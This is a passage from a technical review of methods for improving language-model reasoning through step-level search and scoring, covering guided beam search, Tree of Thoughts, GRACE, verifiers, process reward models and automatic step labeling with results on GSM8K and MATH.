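Guided search raised the accuracy of a single program by 8.2 points, but self-consistency was equally accurate with about a quarter of the tokens. Adding a vote to guided search raised accuracy by another five points but used 74 times as many tokens as self-consistency. The table does not show how accurate self-consistency would be with 550,000 tokens.

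Much of the single-program gain also came from the search itself. When Xie and colleagues ranked the steps using only *P*, accuracy was 77.1%, so 5.1 of the 8.2 points required no self-evaluation. Using only *C* gave 74.5%. The two scores seem to complement each other, since *C* was better at finding logical errors and *P* mostly reflected how natural the text was. But *C* also gave low scores to a correct program with badly chosen variable names and high scores to a plausible argument with a wrong conclusion.

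The best evidence for judging steps early is that guided search helped more on longer solutions, as one would expect if it prevents errors from accumulating. On GSM8K, it added 5.5 points for solutions with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points for those with nine or more.

Xie and colleagues also tested a version of guided search that sampled only two continuations per partial solution, using Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta. It scored 46.1% on GSM8K with 12,600 tokens, while self-consistency scored 41.8% with 13,900. Guided search also scored higher with fewer tokens on the other four sets of mathematics problems, though its lead on one of them was less than a point.

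On commonsense questions, the version that uses less compute scored slightly below self-consistency. It scored 70.6% against 71.0% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, and 74.0% against 74.4% on CommonsenseQA. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the short chains of thought in these tasks, which leave few steps to correct. Their data also suggest that the search had little basis for choosing between right and wrong solutions, because the two had nearly the same distribution of scores.

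Xie and colleagues give a different explanation for tasks on which the model already did well. Guided search barely changed Codex's accuracy on two such tasks, from 96.7% to 96.8% on a counting task and from 98.5% to 98.4% on questions about sports. They say a confident model produces candidates with too little variety for the search to find a better one, even at a high temperature. These two tasks cannot confirm the explanation, because there were few errors left to fix. If the explanation holds more widely, guided search will help least on problems where the model is confidently wrong.

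### Tree of Thoughts: asking whether a step leads anywhere

A reasoning step can be correct and still make the problem unsolvable. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. With other starting numbers, a step that leaves 1, 2 and 3 may be arithmetically correct, but no combination of those numbers makes 24.

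Tree of Thoughts therefore has the model judge whether the goal can still be reached. The model proposes several next steps, tries a few quick calculations with the remaining numbers, and rates each position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The system collects three ratings per position and keeps the best five positions after each step. Because the ratings are words, the method works even when a developer does not give access to the model's probabilities. Xie and colleagues could not run their search on GPT-4 because they lacked that access.

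Tree of Thoughts provides the strongest result for judging steps before the solution is complete. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games, and it solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought, 9% with a vote over 100 chains and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. At least one of the 100 chains was right in only 49% of the games, so no discriminator could have done better than that by choosing among them. Tree of Thoughts generated fewer tokens per game than the 100 chains (5,500 against 6,700) but cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

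The method suits the Game of 24 unusually well because the first step matters so much and a few sums can often show whether a position is hopeless. On 100 GSM8K questions, a simpler version raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 86% to 90%. When positions are hard to rate individually, the model can compare them and vote. GPT-4 did this with plans for short pieces of writing. Across 100 pairs, human judges preferred the resulting text 41 times and ordinary chain-of-thought writing 21 times.

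GPT-4's ratings helped a search solve small crosswords, even though they were sometimes wrong. The search filled in one word at a time and turned back whenever GPT-4 rated a remaining clue impossible. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles, but sometimes abandoned a correct grid because GPT-4 did not recognise a rare word such as "agend". When the search ignored these ratings and did not turn back, it found correct grids for three puzzles it had otherwise failed to solve, but the share of correct words in its final answers fell from 60% to 41.5%.

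In the Game of 24, the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the ratings. The system solved 64% of games when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31% when the roles were reversed. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the generator and the discriminator separately, each time replacing the other with a simulated one of fixed accuracy. Larger models proposed much better steps in the Game of 24, but all sizes were about equally good at rating them.

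The same study tested logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Tree of Thoughts often did worse on these than an ordinary chain of thought, and did better only when the simulated discriminator was highly accurate. The puzzles offer far fewer choices than the Game of 24, so a search has less to explore. A larger model may therefore improve guided search mainly by writing better steps, which weakens the hope that self-scoring will become reliable as models grow.

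### Reasoning via Planning: revising a score by looking ahead

Beam search cannot recover a good step after discarding it. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, Reasoning via Planning, that reduces this risk by revising each step's value as the search explores what follows. The same model proposes steps, predicts their results and helps score them. On a word problem, for example, it proposes a smaller question and answers it, and the next question builds on that answer.

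The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning algorithm best known from programs that play board games. Each round follows a path through the existing tree, adds new steps at its end and continues one of them to a final answer. The scores along the way then update the value of every step on the path. To decide which step to follow, the search picks the one with the highest

*Q* + *w*√(ln *N* / *n*),

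where *Q* is the step's estimated value, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of visits to the position after the step, and *w* sets how much to favour neglected steps. Suppose *w* = 1 and the search has visited a position ten times. A step with *Q* = 0.7 and eight visits gets 1.24, while a step with *Q* = 0.5 and two visits gets 1.57. The search tries the second step again, despite its lower value, because it has less evidence about it.

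Hao and colleagues combine several scores. One is the probability of the step, as in guided beam search. Another is the share of answers that agree when the model answers a smaller question several times. A third is the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether a step is correct or, on GSM8K, whether the smaller question is helpful. Some tasks also have their own score, such as the number of goal conditions a new arrangement meets in Blocksworld, where the model must rearrange stacks of blocks.

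With this method, Meta's LLaMA-33B solved 64% of a set of Blocksworld problems, while the much stronger GPT-4 solved about 48% with a chain of thought. On GSM8K, voting over the answers from ten rounds of search gave 51.6% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for voting over ten chains of thought. However, the search used more computation in the GSM8K comparison, because each round takes many more calls to the model than a single chain.

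The model's own verdicts on whether each step was correct contributed little to these results. On Blocksworld, the search solved only 14% of problems when it used the verdicts alone. It solved 88% when it used the probability of each step and the count of goal conditions, and adding the verdicts raised this to 91%. On 300 GSM8K questions, the verdicts raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0% after one round of search, but only from 44.7% to 45.0% after ten.

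### What became of the approach

The idea of using a model to predict the results of actions has spread to software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what a web page will look like after a click or typing. The agent searches over these predicted pages before it acts, and it outperformed agents that only react to the current page. The survey leaves open whether the knowledge a model gains from text is enough for reliable planning.

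For reasoning problems, many later systems train a separate model to score the steps. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trained discriminator gives less noisy scores, but self-evaluation takes less computation and so leaves more for exploring. It warns that when scores are only weakly related to correctness, the search picks out wrong steps that score well, so additional computation can lower accuracy. In such cases it recommends ranking finished solutions or taking a vote among a few of them. Developers also use tree search to produce good solutions as training data, so that the model learns to reason better without a search.

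Self-scoring is now also used in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. In any round, the model can guess all the remaining blanks, so a discriminator can judge a rough draft of the whole solution instead of only its first few steps.

*PRISM* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Prism, that uses a model's own scores to stop work on poor drafts early. Prism starts with 16 drafts and lets them develop for a while, because the earliest guesses are too unstable to judge. It then asks the model whether each draft is likely to be correct and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It keeps the best drafts and makes variations of them by blanking out some of the words about which the model is least certain. Prism reduces the number of drafts to a target, at most eight in the experiments,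 then completes these and takes a vote.

With LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, Prism reached 85.3% on GSM8K using 1,048 runs of the model, plus a few dozen short checks. A vote over 16 complete solutions reached 87.5% but needed 4,096 runs. On 500 problems from MATH, Prism scored 42.8%, compared with 38.0% for the 16-solution vote. The reduction in runs was less consistent with other models. With LLaDA 2.0-mini, Prism scored 75.9% on GSM8K using 2,072 runs, hardly better than the 74.5% from a vote over eight solutions using 2,048.

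Bai and colleagues also tested how much the self-scores mattered by discarding drafts at random instead. LLaDA-8B still reached 81.6% on GSM8K, 3.7 points lower than with self-scores. Using another model as the discriminator raised accuracy to 87.4% with Qwen3-8B but lowered it to 84.4% with the older Qwen-7B. Either model roughly doubled the number of parameters held in memory.

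## The view that a separate discriminator should choose each step

Training a generator to predict text does not directly reward it for making a correct step more probable than a wrong one. When the generator scores its own steps, it relies on the same knowledge that produced them. Supporters of a separate discriminator therefore train a second model on examples of right and wrong reasoning and use it to choose which steps to keep.

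*GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Meta's LLaMA-13B received a GSM8K question and a correct start to the solution. The model assigned the highest probabilities to wrong next steps and a much lower probability to the correct one. Further training on reference solutions does not necessarily help, because the model may learn those solutions too closely and give a low probability to other correct ones.

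### Ranking finished solutions

The best-known early discriminator judged whole solutions. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator on the GSM8K training problems, stopping after two passes through the data because further training made its solutions less varied. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. On new problems, the system used best-of-N with 100 solutions.

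A system with a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a generator of 175 billion parameters working alone. OpenAI also gave a test from GSM8K to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%. The system scored 55% on the same problems. However, the verifier gave no benefit when there were too few training problems, probably because it memorised the answers.

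The verifier may not have checked the reasoning very thoroughly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of correctness. Accuracy rose as the verifier was given more solutions to rank, up to about 400, and then fell. They attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool.

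Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, work out the limit for a simple verifier that only accepts or rejects. Suppose a share *p* of the solutions is right, and the verifier accepts all of these along with a share *α* of the wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*).

If 20% of solutions are right and the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed 71%, however many solutions the system samples. Rejecting some right solutions does less harm, because the system can make up for it by sampling more.

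Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier that scored each solution after every token, but they used the scores only to rank 100 finished solutions. Ranking could not produce a correct answer when all 100 were wrong.

### Steering text as the model writes it

A way to act earlier came from research on controlling style. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted to give a model's text some attribute *a*, such as formality, without retraining the model. They used Bayes' theorem to adjust the probability of each token:

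*P*(token | text so far, *a*) ∝ *P*(token | text so far) × *P*(*a* | text so far and token).

The generator gives each candidate word a probability, which is multiplied by a small classifier's estimate of the chance that the text will be formal if that word is chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator gives "want" a probability of 0.4 and "prefer" 0.1, and the classifier gives the text a 10% chance of being formal after "want" and 80% after "prefer". The products are 0.04 and 0.08, so "prefer" becomes twice as likely as "want".

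Earlier methods had also reweighted tokens, but Yang and Klein's classifier predicts whether the *finished* text will have the attribute, which lets the method plan ahead. When a line of verse had to end with a rhyme for "fear", the method wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that "clear" would fall on the tenth syllable. In a test of completing Shakespeare's couplets, 44% of its lines had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence, compared with 21% for a model retrained for the task and none for the original generator.

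### GRACE: the same rule for reasoning steps

Khalifa and colleagues' method, GRACE, applies this rule to whole steps, because it is often unclear what it would mean for a single token to be correct. (The 2026 benchmark of the same name, described earlier, is a different work.) Let *q* be the question, *r* the steps so far, *s* a candidate for the next step and *c* the event that this step is correct. By Bayes' theorem,

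*p*(*s* | *c*, *r*, *q*) = *p*(*s* | *r*, *q*) × *p*(*c* | *s*, *r*, *q*) / *p*(*c* | *r*, *q*).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one comes first. The generator supplies *p*(*s* | *r*, *q*), or *p* for short. For the chance that the step is correct, Khalifa and colleagues substitute e^*D*, where *D* is the discriminator's score. Taking logarithms turns the product into log *p* + *D*. They then add a weight *β*, which gives the final score:

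(1 − *β*) log *p* + *βD*.

At *β* = 0.5, this ranks the candidates exactly as log *p* + *D* does. Any other weight departs from Bayes' theorem, which is why Yang and Klein left out a similar weight. The departure matters less for GRACE, because its discriminator only learns to score right steps above wrong ones, so e^*D* is not a true probability anyway. Khalifa and colleagues chose values of *β* from 0.5 to 0.8 by trial and error on separate problems.

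Suppose step A has *p* = 0.4 and *D* = −1, the lowest score the discriminator can give, and step B has *p* = 0.1 and *D* = 1, the highest.

| | Score of step A | Score of step B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0.5 | −0.96 | −0.65 | B |
| *β* = 0.2 | −0.93 | −1.64 | A |

The choice changes at a *β* of about 0.41. The weight also limits how much the discriminator's score can offset the generator's probabilities. At *β* = 0.5, a step can be chosen over one that the generator makes up to about 7 times more probable, and at *β* = 0.7, up to about 100 times. In the experiments, accuracy rose with *β* up to a point and then fell, so the generator's probabilities were still useful.

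The generator samples 10 or 20 candidates for the next step, GRACE keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats until there is an answer. The generator needs no retraining.

### Training the discriminator

The discriminator learns from pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so Khalifa and colleagues create the pairs automatically from correct worked solutions to the training problems.

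First, they sampled solutions from a generator and kept only those with a wrong final answer, since each of these must contain a mistake. They collected 80,000 to 100,000 such solutions per task. Editing correct steps to create artificial mistakes did not help because the results were too easy to spot and unlike the errors a model makes.

The second stage finds the mistakes by aligning each wrong solution with the reference. Because the two solutions may differ in length, Khalifa and colleagues use the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, a standard method for comparing biological sequences. It pairs the steps of the two solutions in order, keeping the total penalty as low as possible. Pairing two steps carries a larger penalty the less similar they are in meaning, and leaving a step unpaired carries a fixed penalty. The algorithm builds a table of the lowest total penalties for longer and longer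 beginnings of the two solutions, then traces back through the table to find the best pairing.

A program then goes through the aligned steps:

- If the wrong solution lacks a reference step, the program adds that step to the correct beginning.
- If the wrong solution has an extra step, that step becomes a wrong example, and the next reference step becomes the right one.
- If two steps are paired, the program compares their results. If these match, the sampled step joins the correct beginning. If not, the two steps become a training pair and the program stops.

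In the apples problem, the reference solution is 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Suppose a wrong solution has 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 × 6 = 18. The two solutions differ at the second step, so the discriminator learns to score 3 + 6 = 9 higher than 3 × 6 = 18 when the previous step is 23 − 20 = 3.

Comparing a solution with a single reference can mislabel a valid step. For example, a solution might correctly begin with 23 + 6 = 29 and then make an error by writing 29 − 20 = 19. If the algorithm pairs the first step with 23 − 20 = 3 from the reference, the program labels that step incorrect because the results differ. The alignment is still better than pairing steps by position, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points on GSM8K and 5.9 on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems.

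The third stage trains the discriminator with a max-margin loss. For a right step with score *D*⁺ and a wrong one with score *D*⁻, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻)).

If the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is 0.6, and training pushes them further apart. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

GRACE was much more accurate when its discriminator learned by comparing steps in pairs. On GSM8K development problems, it reached 38.2% with the max-margin loss and 37.6% with another pairwise loss, but 16.8% when the discriminator learned to label each step separately as correct or incorrect.

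Agrawal and colleagues found a related problem in a newer discriminator with 7 billion parameters, which accepted 95.4% of correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to training data in which correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, which makes a model trained on separately labeled steps accept too readily. Training on pairs, with many additional and harder wrong steps, raised the share of wrong steps rejected to 52.9% but lowered the share of correct steps accepted to 87.3%. Adding more separately labeled examples raised the share of wrong steps rejected to only 33.5%. Agrawal and colleagues consider the tradeoff from training on pairs worthwhile because wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections in both search and best-of-N.

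### What GRACE achieved

Khalifa and colleagues tested GRACE with FLAN-T5-Large, a Google model of 778 million parameters that they trained on each task, and with LLaMA-7B, which had only six worked examples in its prompt. The discriminator had about 340 million parameters. The percentages of GSM8K problems solved were:

| | FLAN-T5-Large | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9 | 12.9 |
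| Self-consistency | 33.3 | 20.7 |
| GRACE | 34.3 | 16.2 |
| GRACE with self-consistency | 36.3 | 30.9 |

GRACE alone was better than greedy decoding with both models, but with LLaMA-7B it was 4.5 points worse than a simple vote (self-consistency). Combining GRACE with voting gave the best results, but each solution in the combined vote required 10 or 20 candidates per step, so the last row used far more computation than self-consistency alone.

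The discriminator produced nearly all of GRACE's improvement over greedy decoding. When Khalifa and colleagues set *β* to zero, so that only the generator's probabilities counted, accuracy was 27.5% with FLAN-T5-Large and 12.5% with LLaMA-7B. In Xie and colleagues' guided beam search, by contrast, the generator's probabilities alone produced more than half the gain.

GRACE helped most on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, where it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 54.0% to 84.9%, six points above voting. It helped less on a task about tracking shuffled objects, where it raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 29.3% to 33.9%, about what guessing would score. Khalifa and colleagues think most of the candidate steps were wrong, which would have left the discriminator few good ones to choose from.

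They also tested a verifier that judges whole solutions. It scored 20.5% on GSM8K with FLAN-T5-Large and 9.6% with LLaMA-7B, worse than greedy decoding. They blame its training labels, which mark a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, even if its reasoning is faulty. That cannot be the full explanation, because Cobbe and colleagues trained a successful verifier with the same kind of label. Cobbe's verifier was also much larger, so the smaller one's failure is weak evidence against judging whole solutions.

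GRACE also seems to have reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers. On 200 GSM8K questions that greedy decoding and GRACE both answered correctly, a human annotator found a major mistake in 9.0% of the greedy solutions and 5.0% of GRACE's, a difference of only eight solutions. When GPT-3.5 judged solutions to about 300 questions, the drop was smaller, from 7.0% to 5.2%.

### When an earlier step is already wrong

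GRACE's derivation assumes that all the steps so far are correct, and its training pairs never follow an error. In use, earlier steps are often wrong. GPT-3.5 judged only 53.5% of GRACE's partial solutions on GSM8K to be correct, compared with 46.5% for greedy decoding. In the rest of GRACE's partial solutions, the discriminator was scoring steps that followed an error, which it was not trained on, and the most useful next step might have been one that corrected the mistake. GRACE also keeps only one partial solution and never backtracks, so it cannot switch to another branch after an error.

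GRACE also cannot decline to answer, because it takes the best candidate even if all of them are bad. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a procedure in which the discriminator accepts or rejects each candidate step, and the system returns "I don't know" if the discriminator rejects them all. The chance of returning a wrong chain of reasoning depends on how often the discriminator accepts a wrong step. Rejecting correct steps only leaves more questions unanswered.

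### Correct steps that lead nowhere

GRACE scores whether the current step is correct, while FUDGE predicts how the text will turn out. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a search should go back to predicting the outcome, because a correct step can lead to a dead end, as in the Game of 24. Their discriminator estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer.

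The discriminator can be trained without labels for individual steps. Yu and colleagues sample complete solutions and label every partial solution 1 if the full solution ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the squared difference between the discriminator's score and the label. If ten solutions share the same first step and seven of them end correctly, the best single score for that step is the average of the labels, 0.7, which estimates the chance that a solution starting with that step will end correctly.

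The difference matters much more in some tasks than in others. Yu and colleagues compared labels for whether a step was correct with labels for whether it was correct and contributed to the right answer. The two agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% of the time in the Game of 24. Accordingly, a discriminator trained on correctness and one trained on final answers guided a search about equally well on GSM8K, but the one trained on correctness failed in the Game of 24. With 20 candidates at each step, the discriminator trained on final answers raised Llama2-7B's success in the Game of 24 from 11% to 78.7%, compared with 65.3% for ranking 20 finished solutions.

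Some newer systems judge both whether a step is correct and what will follow from it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) trains a separate discriminator for each. Its correctness labels stop at the first wrong step, as GRACE's do.

### Doing without reference solutions

Yu and colleagues' method also avoids GRACE's need for reference solutions, since it requires only final answers. Four of the six tasks on which Khalifa and colleagues tested GRACE had no worked solutions, so they had GPT-3.5 write some and kept those that reached the right answer. This requires a capable enough model, and some of the solutions kept may still contain faulty reasoning.

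Another option is to reuse a discriminator from a related task. Khalifa and colleagues found that one trained on GSM8K had a relative accuracy loss of only 7% to 8% when used on MultiArith or SVAMP. One trained on SVAMP lost 26.6% on MultiArith. SVAMP has simpler problems and provided only 432 training questions, compared with 6,400 from GSM8K.

*PATHFINDER* (Golovneva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) used an existing model that detects contradictions between sentences. If a new step contradicts the question or an earlier step, the generator rewrites it, and the search drops the branch if the rewrites keep failing. The method needs no training on the task, but it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 11.0% to 11.3% when it picked the final solution by similarity to the other candidates. Having a GPT-3.5 model pick the final solution raised accuracy to 15.4%, about the same as self-consistency.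 A general contradiction detector seems to be a poor substitute for a discriminator trained on mathematical mistakes.

### Guiding an unfamiliar generator

A discriminator would be most convenient if developers could train it once and use it with any generator. Khalifa and colleagues tested this indirectly when, to save time, they trained LLaMA's discriminators on FLAN-T5's mistakes for every task except MultiArith. On the mathematics tasks, GRACE alone beat voting whenever the discriminator had learned from the same generator's mistakes, and lost in the two cases where it had not. Those two were LLaMA-7B on GSM8K and on SVAMP, where GRACE scored 49.7% and voting 52.4%. The pattern did not extend to symbolic puzzles. On a coin-flip tracking puzzle, a discriminator trained on FLAN-T5's mistakes raised LLaMA-13B to 77.7%, compared with 65.5% for voting.

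*PRM-BAS* (2025) provides a more direct comparison, using models that reason about images and text. It trained a discriminator on solutions from two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, then used it to guide generators whose solutions were not in the training data. Qwen2VL-2B's average score on four tests rose from 43.5% to 54.8%, while that of InternVL2-2B, which comes from another family, rose from 43.4% to 50.9%. The paper attributes the smaller gain to InternVL's different writing style.

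Differences in ability between models can matter too. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) used a discriminator trained on a weaker model's solutions to guide a stronger generator. The discriminator still helped, but it sometimes scored bad solutions highly. According to the paper, it may also learn to give a step a low score because the weaker model could not finish the problem from there, even though a stronger model could have. This risk applies to discriminators that predict success, such as Yu and colleagues'. GRACE avoids it by comparing steps with a reference.

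An unsuitable discriminator can also change which method works best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tested several discriminators and found that best-of-N usually did better with some and step-by-step search with others. It attributes the difference to discriminators scoring text from generators unlike those in their training data.

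## Process reward models and where their labels come from

GRACE's discriminator learns by comparing two steps. The process reward model, now the most common kind of discriminator for single steps, instead learns from a label on each step and gives every step a score between 0 and 1. The training is routine, but the labels are hard to get because the answer keys that let a program check final answers don't cover the steps.

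### From step scores to a solution score

The model reads the problem *x* and the steps up to the current one, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, and computes a number *f*. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), turns this number into a score:

*r*ₜ = σ(*f*(*x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)).

An *f* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and an *f* of 2 gives 0.88. Each training step has a label *y*ₜ, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

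*L* = −Σₜ [*y*ₜ log *r*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *r*ₜ)].

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

Some developers give a language model a new output layer that computes *f*. Others train the model to predict one of two special tokens after each step and use the probability of the "correct" token as *r*ₜ. With only two tokens, the formula is the same, and *f* is the difference between their raw scores. Both methods score all the steps of a solution in one pass.

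Best-of-N needs a single score for the whole solution. Developers usually take the product of the step scores, the lowest of them or the last one, and the choice can change which solution wins:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Solution B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

B scores higher under the minimum because it has no weak step, but A scores higher under the product, partly because B has an extra step to multiply. The appropriate rule depends on what the scores mean, which depends on the labels.

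### Labels from people

The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers compared a process reward model with an outcome reward model, which learns only whether a whole solution is right. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, far more labels and the harder MATH problems.

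For "Let's Verify Step by Step", OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to write one step per line, then had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems include 4,500 of the 5,000 in MATH's test set, so the researchers tested their models on the remaining 500, which many later papers also use and which are known as MATH500.

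Lightman and colleagues trained on the labels only up to the first wrong step. This made the comparison between outcome and process reward models fairer, because both learn the same thing from a correct solution, and the process reward model learns only one extra fact from a wrong one, the location of its first error. It also means that each score estimates the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps were. The researchers multiplied these scores to estimate the chance that the whole solution is right.

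Labels on obvious mistakes are not very informative, so the researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from their best process reward model so far. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the model several times as new labels came in.

In the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. Best-of-N solved 78.2% of the problems with the process reward model and 72.4% with the outcome reward model, while majority voting solved 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. It also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% solved, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

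The comparison was not controlled, because the two models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, but they had not been selected for difficulty. The outcome model also learned to approve solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained much smaller models on the same solutions. The large model labelled each step for one group of small models and each solution as a whole for another. For a third group, the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right.

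Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Labeling whole solutions with the large model also worked noticeably better than labeling them by their final answers, so some of the outcome model's disadvantage came from solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

In the same small-scale setting, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the model that chose them brought no further gain and made the process unstable. This is good evidence for how the researchers selected solutions for PRM800K, but not for the repeated retraining.

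OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), also argues, on safety grounds, that rewarding each correct step trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues did not test this, because they used the labels to train the discriminator and left the generator unchanged.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that only an expert can follow. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. It samples new continuations from every step and counts the step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it. Yu and colleagues' discriminator, described above, predicts much the same thing, but it learned from the outcomes of finished solutions.

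To label a step, a model called the completer continues the solution from that step *N* times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer. If *c* of the answers match, the soft label is *c*/*N*. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer matches, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a solution to the apples problem begins with the wrong step 23 + 20 = 43, and the completer continues it eight times. Five continuations add 6 and reach 49. The other three start again, subtract the 20 apples the cafeteria used, and reach 9. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1. With hard labels, the process reward model would learn to accept a wrong step because later text corrected it. Conversely, a correct step gets a 0 under either rule if it leads to a difficult calculation that the completer gets wrong all eight times.

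With hard labels, using more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to get a 1 and a correct step less likely to get a 0. Suppose the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time. The chance that the step gets a 1 is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. But if a correct step leads to the right answer 30% of the time, its chance of getting a 0 drops from 24% with four continuations to 6% with eight. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) varies the number of continuations from 6 to 32.

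Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand to check the procedure. Hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time, but became less accurate with more continuations. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations were added, though discriminators trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Earlier automatic methods, which compared steps with a reference solution, were right at most 76% of the time. The completer's labels were markedly worse when it had not already trained on the questions.

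GSM8K problems are easy, so the 86% may not hold for harder ones. A better completer doesn't necessarily help either. When *Athena* (2025) used a thinking model to write the continuations, the model usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step. As a result, more than 98% of steps were labeled correct, and the labels contained almost no information about errors.

Even so, Math-Shepherd's labels produced useful discriminators. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, used the lowest step score as the solution's score and picked the best of 256 solutions. With LLaMA2-70B as the generator, the percentages of problems solved were:

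| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.0 | 39.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 91.8 | 40.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 93.2 | 44.5 |

Math-Shepherd's lead over the outcome model on MATH500 was only 1.7 points with a stronger generator, DeepSeek-67B. It also did better on MATH500 than a process reward model trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to having about four times as much data, and to PRM800K containing GPT-4's mistakes rather than those of the open models they tested. This fits the evidence from GRACE that discriminators work best on a familiar generator. Discriminator size also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter discriminator judging a 70-billion-parameter generator did worse than a vote among the generator's answers.

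### Finding the first error with fewer samples

Sampling from every step takes a lot of computation. At eight continuations per step, a 16-step solution needs 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. Training needs labels only up to the first error, so OmegaPRM looks for that error by binary search, which halves the range of steps to search on each try.

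Given a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, the algorithm first samples eight continuations from the end of step 8. If any of them reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first eight steps as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. Four rounds narrow the range to one step and use 32 continuations, compared with 128 for sampling eight from every step. For *M* steps and *k* continuations per sampled step, the total falls from *kM* to about *k* log₂ *M*. The method assumes that a continuation reaches the right answer only when the steps before it are correct, so a single continuation that recovers from an earlier error can make the algorithm search the wrong half.

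OmegaPRM also saves the continuations for further searches. If some continuations from a position succeed and others fail, each failure is a new wrong solution whose first error the algorithm can look for. It gives each failed continuation the priority

*Q* = α^(1−*m*) × β^(*ℓ*/*L*),

where *m* is the share of continuations from that position that succeeded and *ℓ* is the continuation's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and *L* = 500. A failed continuation of 500 tokens gets 0.76 if three quarters of the others from the same position succeeded, but only 0.54 if one quarter did. The algorithm therefore favours mistakes that the model usually avoids, for much the same reason that Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong solutions. A second term in the priority favours positions with few earlier visits.

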